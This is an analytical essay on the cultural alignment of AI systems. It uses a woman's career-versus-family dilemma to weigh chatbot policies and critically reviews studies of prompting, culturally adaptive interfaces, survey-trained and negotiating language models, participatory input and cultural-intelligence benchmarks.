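Human rights give the strongest support for protecting her choice. Chatham House describes them as an existing and flexible baseline for governing AI, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes free choice of employment. In a law journal article, Cao argues against exceptions to human rights for cultural practices that violate them, partly because such exceptions are especially harmful to women.

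Her right to choose her work means that a chatbot should not tell her the decision belongs to her husband, or help him force her out of her job. But she could also exercise that right by resigning, so the right does not determine which choice a chatbot should recommend. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues more broadly that the Universal Declaration cannot replace ethics.

Rights can also conflict. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights entitles the family to protection by society and the state. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments rarely defend slavery or genocide on cultural grounds. In less extreme cases, cultures often disagree more about which rights should come first than about what the rights are. This can justify different advice about balancing work and family, but not denying that a woman has a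 say.

Setting out both views gives her more to consider, but a developer has to decide what those views are. The "family's view" might be a stereotype that her in-laws would not recognise. Presenting only two views may also leave out the most useful options, such as working part-time, postponing the decision or asking her husband to do more at home. And if one view is that wives must obey, giving it equal space could make it seem that she has no right to refuse.

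Asking what she wants requires the fewest guesses about her. But her answer may reflect what others have taught her to want, or what she thinks she can get. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. If she has never seen a married woman in her family keep a job, she might say that she does not mind stopping work. She might also be afraid, or share her phone with her husband. An AI system could also ask what would happen if she said no, and whether she feels safe.

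Some supporters of relational ethics would object that affirming her autonomy already takes the individualist side, and that asking what she wants does too, because the question treats her wishes as the thing that matters. *The Ubuntu Way*, which is about AI in health research, notes that Western ethics treats people as able to make moral choices independently of others. It argues that in Africa, respect for persons has often rested on their being part of a community. *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Mhlambi and Tiribelli, 2023) argues that AI ethics should replace the usual principle of autonomy with a relational one.

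They are right that the question is not neutral. But it excludes less than the alternatives do, because she can answer that she wants what is best for the family, or that she wants her mother-in-law to help decide. A chatbot that assumed she thought this way would give her little chance to say otherwise. Relational autonomy does not require obedience either. If relationships shape people's ability to choose, a family damages her autonomy by threatening to cut her off and strengthens it by helping with childcare.

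People who disagree about autonomy may therefore still agree about how to treat her. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* argues that people can sometimes agree on practical issues while disagreeing about abstract values. A liberal might want the chatbot to ask about her relatives because she cares about them, and a Confucian because her roles partly make her who she is. The most defensible policy is probably for the chatbot to ask first, set out several options if she is undecided, and always respect her right to refuse. It would still use local norms to understand what she may face.

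### Whether the right values depend on the use

All four policies assume that the woman is talking to a general adviser. Bravansky and colleagues argue that the relevant values depend on the system and how people use it. They want developers to find out which values matter to people in each setting and to let users help shape how the system behaves.

They support the first part of this claim with earlier research, which found that people's preferences about AI vary with the task and that some marginalised communities have shown unexpected trust in medical AI. A country's average on a general values survey would not reveal this.

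For the second part, they ran a small experiment with GPT-4o. They used 72 survey questions with two possible answers and told the model to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It either picked an answer directly, reasoned before answering, or gave an opinion in one of ten open-ended scenarios, such as a radio interview or a newspaper editorial. They then measured how closely the model's answers matched those of real people in each country, with higher scores meaning a closer match:

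| Country | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Open-ended scenarios | Scenario replies with no clear answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Bravansky and colleagues conclude that the form of an interaction fundamentally shapes a model's cultural alignment, but their results support a weaker claim. Scores changed by at most 0.08 across the three formats, and the margins of error overlap in every country. The order of the countries also stayed the same, with the United States and Japan tied for first and India last. If format mattered as much as they suggest, one might expect that order to change.

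The most striking difference is in the last column. About a third of the model's long replies did not clearly take either side, and the researchers excluded them from the scores. Some may have been evasive, but others may have described disagreement within the country, which could be the best answer. A survey format hides such disagreement because the model has to choose a side. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one task.

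The argument about use is more convincing than the experiment, because in the career case the appropriate behaviour varies with the tool even though the country is the same. If the woman uses a translation tool to read a message from her mother-in-law, the tool should convey the demand faithfully, without softening it or adding a defence of working women. A job-search tool can reasonably assume that she wants work. A counselling tool that both spouses use has to be fair to both, so it cannot simply take her side.

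This approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may translate a message, rewrite a CV and discuss a marriage in one conversation. It also raises the question of who counts as a user. If a husband asks for help writing a message to make his wife feel guilty about working, he is the user, but the message affects her. Similarly, if the users of a worker-tracking system are the employers who buy it, following users' values means following the employers' values.

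Studying values in context can show what people believe, but not whether an AI system should endorse those beliefs. Suppose most users of a matrimonial app think that wives should stop working. This finding is more specific than a national average and may better predict what the next user believes, but it does not follow that the app should advise her to resign.

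## Tests of design responses

Developers who want a system to suit more cultures can change its interface, its training, the people who judge its answers, or where it is built. Researchers have tested versions of all these responses, mostly by comparing a model's answers with survey data. Very few have observed people using an adapted system.

### Interfaces built from Hofstede's scores

In 2000 the designer Aaron Marcus and his co-author Emilie Gould proposed that web designers use Hofstede's country scores to decide how a site should look and work. *Cross-Cultural User-Interface Design for Work, Home, Play, and On the Way* (Marcus 2010) gives rules for countries with high power distance, such as guiding users through structured information and featuring leaders more than customers. For countries high on uncertainty avoidance, his article *Are You Cultured?* in the programming magazine Dr.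 Dobb's recommends limiting choices and showing users the consequences of an action before they take it.

The article supports these rules with existing websites. Belgium scores 94 on uncertainty avoidance and the United Kingdom 35, and the Belgian airline Sabena had a much simpler home page than British Airways. But two airlines can differ in many ways besides nationality. Burgmann, Kitchen and Williams (2006), in *Does culture matter on the web?*, compared German, Greek and British sites and found that some features fitted Hofstede's dimensions while others contradicted them. Marcus and Baumgartner, in *A Visible Language Analysis of User-Interface Design Components and Culture Dimensions*, call it an open question whether Hofstede's findings explain such differences. A website also shows only what its designers chose, which may not be what visitors find easiest to use.

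In 2011, Reinecke and Bernstein, in *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces*, reported a test with users. They had built MOCCA, an online to-do list that arranges itself differently for each person. It asks where people have lived and for how long, then averages those countries' Hofstede scores:

User's score = sum of (country's score × share of life spent there)

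A 30-year-old who had spent 24 years in Venezuela (12 for individualism) and six in the United States (91) would score 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 91, or about 28. MOCCA compares each of the user's five scores with the world average, classes it as low, medium or high, and chooses features accordingly. These are some of its rules:

| Feature | Dimension | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours | Individualism | Many | Few |
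| Navigation | Power distance | Nested menus | Flat menus |
| Editing buttons | Power distance | Appear when the mouse passes over | Always visible |
| Details of each task | Long-term orientation | Hidden until the user clicks | Visible and colour-coded |
| Help | Uncertainty avoidance | Short tips | A permanent guide |

Hofstede warned against using his national average scores to judge individuals. Reinecke and Bernstein agree that these averages do not describe a person's culture, and use them only as a first guess that the user can correct.

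Forty-one people of 25 nationalities, all students or graduates living in Switzerland, tested MOCCA. Each person did three tasks, such as finding a due date, with their own version and three similar tasks with the American version. With their own version they took 22% less time on average (215 seconds instead of 276) and made 69% fewer errors. Twenty-seven people preferred their own version, 12 preferred the American version and two were neutral.

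These are real benefits, but they may have little to do with culture. Nobody tried a version made for someone from a third country, and Reinecke and Bernstein acknowledge that participants might have liked another person's version just as well. The American version may have been harder to use because it hid the editing buttons and most details of each task. Twelve people found the due date with one click in their own version, but only one person did so in the American version. Americans would probably also find a date faster if it were already on the screen.

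If cultural fit explained why people preferred their own version, the preference should have been much weaker among Westerners, whose versions were generally closer to the American one. But 68% of Westerners favoured their own version, compared with 74% of Asians and Latin Americans. (These figures seem to count the two neutral people as favouring their own version.) The difference could disappear if one or two people had answered differently.

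Reinecke and Bernstein report a highly significant majority in both groups, but they appear to have entered the percentages into the test as if they were numbers of people. The test uses a chi-squared statistic, which grows as a split moves away from 50–50. For 100 people who split 68 to 32, it would be:

(68 − 50)² ÷ 50 + (32 − 50)² ÷ 50 = 12.96

This is exactly one of the two published values, and a 74–26 split gives the other, 23.04. But there were only 22 Westerners, and their 15–7 split gives about 2.9, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The majority among the 19 Asians and Latin Americans is just significant, at about 4.3. The mistake does not affect the results for all 41 participants.

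In earlier tests, MOCCA's choices matched 61% of users' preferences, compared with 33% for random choices. This is better evidence of cultural fit, but random choice is too easy a baseline, because giving everyone the most popular version of each feature would also beat it.

Even a clear success for MOCCA would not confirm Marcus and Gould's rules, because MOCCA departs from them in places. In their summary of earlier research, Reinecke and Bernstein associate high power distance with little information on the first screen, but MOCCA gives users from high power distance cultures flat menus and keeps every button visible. MOCCA's designs also depend on which country scores it uses. With Hofstede's original individualism scores, it would give a Japanese user more colours than an American. With The Culture Factor's current scores, 62 for Japan and 60 for the United States, it would probably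 give both the same number.

Adapting software by hand is expensive. Reinecke and Bernstein (2007) describe a program for agricultural advisers in Rwanda that became more efficient after cultural adaptation, but the work took so much time that the cost was prohibitive. Reinecke and Bernstein (2013) present automatic adaptation as a cheaper method. Designers still have to prepare the alternatives and make sure they work together, and five dimensions with three levels each allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

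### Training a model on survey answers

Developers of language models mostly want to adapt the models' answers. Cultural prompting takes little effort but works unevenly, so some researchers instead train models on data from a particular culture. For *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 to represent Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. Each country stands for one region of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

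For every question in the World Values Survey, the researchers divided a fixed number of training examples among the possible answers in proportion to the country's real responses. If 70% of people chose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third, a set of 20 examples would contain 14 of the first, four of the second and two of the third. This preserves minority views that a majority vote would erase. Very rare views can still be lost, because an answer that 2% of people gave would get 0.4 examples, which rounds to zero.

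A language model then turned each survey answer into an open question with a reply of two or three paragraphs, producing about 150,000 examples in all. The survey records what people in Thailand answered but not why, so the model had to invent their reasons. Its instructions were to add cultural context and avoid any "neutralization or moderation of the cultural stance". The model could therefore attach a stereotyped explanation to a real statistic.

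The researchers tested the trained models on ten World Values Survey questions and the VSM. They report that the models captured each country's distinctive characteristics. The World Values Survey test is circular because the models had learned from the same survey. Suppose 80% of people in a country say that children have a duty to care for an ill parent. A model trained to agree 80% of the time will match the country perfectly on that question, but it may still give poor advice to a daughter whose father is ill and whose job is abroad.

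The VSM is a more independent test because its questions were not in the training data. But a model could learn how a country's people fill in questionnaires without learning how they treat one another. Bravansky and colleagues would object to both tests because they think developers should find out which values matter in each use of a system. A tester who agreed with them would start with the daughter's problem and ask people in her position to judge the advice.

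The researchers who studied *taarof*, or Persian ritual politeness, also trained Llama 3 on pairs of better and worse replies. Its share of appropriate replies in scenarios that called for taarof rose from 37.2% to 79.5%, nearly the level of native speakers. This shows that training can teach a model a specific local norm. But the scenarios were role-plays, so the result does not show whether Iranians would prefer talking to the trained model.

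### Negotiation between models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained their models in order to have them negotiate. They wanted to find positions that two cultures could both accept on disputed questions. The process has five steps:

1. Each model starts with a few guidelines that express its culture's core values on the topic, and gives them equal weight.
2. An algorithm adjusts the weights until neither side could raise its own score by changing only its own weights. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
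3. Each model analyses the other's position and drafts new guidelines. Some target weaknesses in that position, some fill gaps and some introduce new ideas.
4. Each model adds its highest-scoring draft if this improves its score.
5. The models repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither can improve.

The score for a guideline has three parts:

Score = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is how similar the guideline's text is to the model's original position, and acceptance is how similar it is to the other side's guidelines. Novelty is higher when the text differs from what the model proposed before. A guideline that repeats the model's original position might get 1.0 for consistency, 0.4 for acceptance and 0 for novelty, giving a score of 7.0. A partial concession with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 would score 7.6, so the model would choose the concession.

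Text similarity is a poor measure of acceptance. "Parents should choose their daughter's husband" and "Parents should not choose their daughter's husband" differ by only one word, so a computer may rate them as very similar. A Nash equilibrium can also be very unfair, because it requires only that neither side can gain by changing its own weights.

In one negotiation, models representing English-speaking and African-Islamic cultures converged on respect for national sovereignty, while human rights became secondary. People mistreated by their own government might not consider this compromise fair.

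The researchers tested seven pairs of countries and report an acceptance rate of 84%, compared with 39% and 41% for two simpler methods. The rate is based on each model's perplexity on the other's replies, which is higher when the model assigns those replies a lower probability. It measures how often the difference between the two models' perplexities shrank. If the perplexities were 10 and 20 before the negotiation and 40 and 42 afterwards, the difference would have fallen from 10 to 2. This would count as progress, even though each model would now assign the other's reply a lower probability.

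Another measure was whether each side kept its values. Across ten basic values, the models kept their positions 56% of the time, compared with 50% for the simpler methods. The best evidence for the method is a plot of the negotiations between the American and Thai models, in which the results were roughly midway between the two starting positions. Ordinary debate between the models drifted towards the American position.

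This test also has a circularity problem. The models' training data came from the World Values Survey, and the 457 topics came from that survey and surveys by the Pew Research Center. The researchers then trained the models further on the negotiated answers and used World Values Survey questions again to show that the two sides had moved closer together. They had also selected topics on which cultures clash, using instructions that listed "collectivism vs individualism" among the conflicts to look for. Both sides ended up more traditional than they began, which is odd because one would expect a compromise to make the more traditional side less so.

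No people took part in the negotiations or judged the results. Each country also had a single model, so the method cannot represent disagreement within a country, such as between a daughter and her parents. The amount of computing needed rises quickly with the number of cultures. Eight countries make 28 pairs, and a hundred would make 4,950. With a machine that had eight high-end graphics processors, the researchers had enough computing power to test only seven of the 28 pairs.

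### Wider participation

Developers can involve people instead of simulating them. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, the article in Communications of the ACM, proposes that raters meet in workshops to debate contested labels. It recommends recruiting people who have lived in the culture concerned, along with experts such as museum curators, and recording who collected and labelled the data. A dataset could also keep several meanings for one object, such as an Akan drum from West Africa, which can recall the slave trade but is also part of everyday social life. The article does not test these proposals.

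The PRISM dataset, released in 2024, contains ratings of language models by 1,500 people born in 75 countries, along with information about their backgrounds. Developers can use it to check whose preferences a model satisfies, but collecting such data does not by itself improve a model.

Feedback is also of little use if people have to choose among near-identical answers, as the survey of 15,000 people in five countries showed. The study's remedy was to offer deliberately varied answers. This did well according to an AI judge, but the participants did not try the new models.

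People can also help write a model's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than a comparison model and was about as capable. The bias test does not show whether the participants preferred the new model, and a vote among Americans gives the rules little authority in Kenya or Japan.

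Deliberation takes much more time than collecting separate ratings. If a group of six discussed each of D3CODE's 4,554 comments for ten minutes, that would take 4,554 paid hours, and covering all eight regions would take eight times as many. Discussion can also hide disagreement. A young woman may be reluctant to contradict an older man from her own community, and the agreed label may then record his opinion as everyone's. Collecting private ratings before the discussion would preserve her opinion.

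### National and regional models

Another response is to build or adapt models locally, as developers have done for Arabic and for Taiwan. A local model may handle the language better and give a country more control over its data, but it will not necessarily match local values more closely.

Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese models portrayed American values better than Chinese values. Their comparison is a useful independent test because they were not promoting a model of their own. It used the VSM, so it measured how well models imitate survey respondents. The developers may also never have tried to make their models culturally Chinese.

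The study of taarof included Dorna, a version of Llama 3 tuned for Persian. Where taarof was expected, Dorna did no better than the general models. Further training on Persian text evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow Persian etiquette. Training on examples of taarof, however, greatly improved performance.

A fairer test would compare a local model with the model it was built from and have local people judge the answers without knowing which was which. Comparing it with an unrelated model could favor whichever was newer or larger. The judges would also have to include people outside the national majority, because a model built in India by engineers from privileged castes, for example, could still serve Dalits badly.

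Training a large model locally from scratch takes far more money and computing power than adapting an existing one. However, an adapted model carries over whatever assumptions the original developers built in.

### A framework for measuring "cultural intelligence"

Most of these tests check one thing, such as survey answers or manners. In March 2026, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, proposed a broader set of tests. The researchers, at Google, divide cultural intelligence into three abilities:

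- *Cultural sensing* is recognising whether culture matters to a question. It does not matter to the chemical symbol for gold, but it does to a typical breakfast.
- *Cultural scoping* is working out which culture is relevant, or noticing that this is unclear. If someone asks whether chips are served hot or cold, a good answer explains that the word means different foods in Britain and America.
- *Cultural fluency* is giving an answer that is accurate, reflects variety within the culture and suits the situation. A description of breakfast in India should mention that northern and southern dishes differ.

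Testers can measure indicators of each ability. They check facts against reliable sources, but people from the culture usually have to judge politeness or tone. Dev and colleagues want to combine both methods in what some researchers call "thick evaluation", which tests whether an answer is correct and whether it makes sense to the people concerned.

The paper reports no model scores and sets no pass mark. Dev and colleagues think the right combination of indicators depends on the product, so different developers could judge the same models differently. Suppose model A scores 90% on facts and 50% on manners, and model B scores 70% and 75%. With equal weights, B leads 72.5% to 70%. If facts count for 70%, A leads 78% to 71.5%. Publishing the separate scores would let users apply their own weights.

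In one of the paper's examples of good answers, someone asks how to disagree with their boss in a meeting, and the model should ask for context. This is a sensible standard, and it avoids guessing from nationality. The example is weaker where it recommends open debate for a Dutch workplace and an indirect approach for a Japanese one, labelling Japan as high in power distance. Hofstede gave Japan a score of 54, one point below the world average that MOCCA uses. A model could therefore pass by repeating a stereotype that Hofstede's score does not support.

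One indicator tests whether a model judges behaviour by local standards, so a model might score well by telling a wife that her husband's family is right to expect her to give up her career. Dev and colleagues recognise that rewarding conformity to dominant norms could reinforce oppression. They propose writing the norms down explicitly so that developers can override the harmful ones, but the framework does not specify which norms are harmful.

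The tests could also become circular. Dev and colleagues suggest using language models both to collect cultural knowledge and to judge answers. If one model supplied a false claim about Indonesian weddings and a similar model judged the answers, a third model could get full marks for repeating the claim. The researchers therefore call for local experts to check the knowledge and for safeguards on AI judges. These checks would have to continue as norms change, which would make the framework expensive to maintain. They also warn that a high score would not show that a system is safe to rely on.

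### Benefits to users, and costs

The table covers the responses that researchers have tested. "Evidence from users" means results from people who used the adapted system themselves.

| Response | Yardstick | Evidence from users | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interfaces adapted by Hofstede scores | Speed, errors and preferences | Yes, but perhaps not because of culture | Designing many alternatives |
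| Training on survey answers | World Values Survey and VSM | None | New training data for every country |
| Training on local manners | Role-play scenarios | None | Experts to write and check examples |
| Negotiation between models | Text similarity, perplexity and survey questions | None | Computing, which grows with the number of pairs |
| Choices among varied answers | AI judge | None for the trained models | Recruiting and paying participants |
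| Public input into principles | Tests of bias and ability | None | Organising a representative vote |
| Local models | VSM and role-play scenarios | None | Training or adapting a separate model |

To fill the gaps in the third column, developers could randomly assign people in several countries to an ordinary chatbot, one adapted to their own country, or one adapted to a different country. Some weeks later, they could ask whether the advice had helped. The MOCCA experiment did not include a version for a different country. If people liked that version as much as their own country's, the adaptation would have improved the chatbot without making it fit their culture better.
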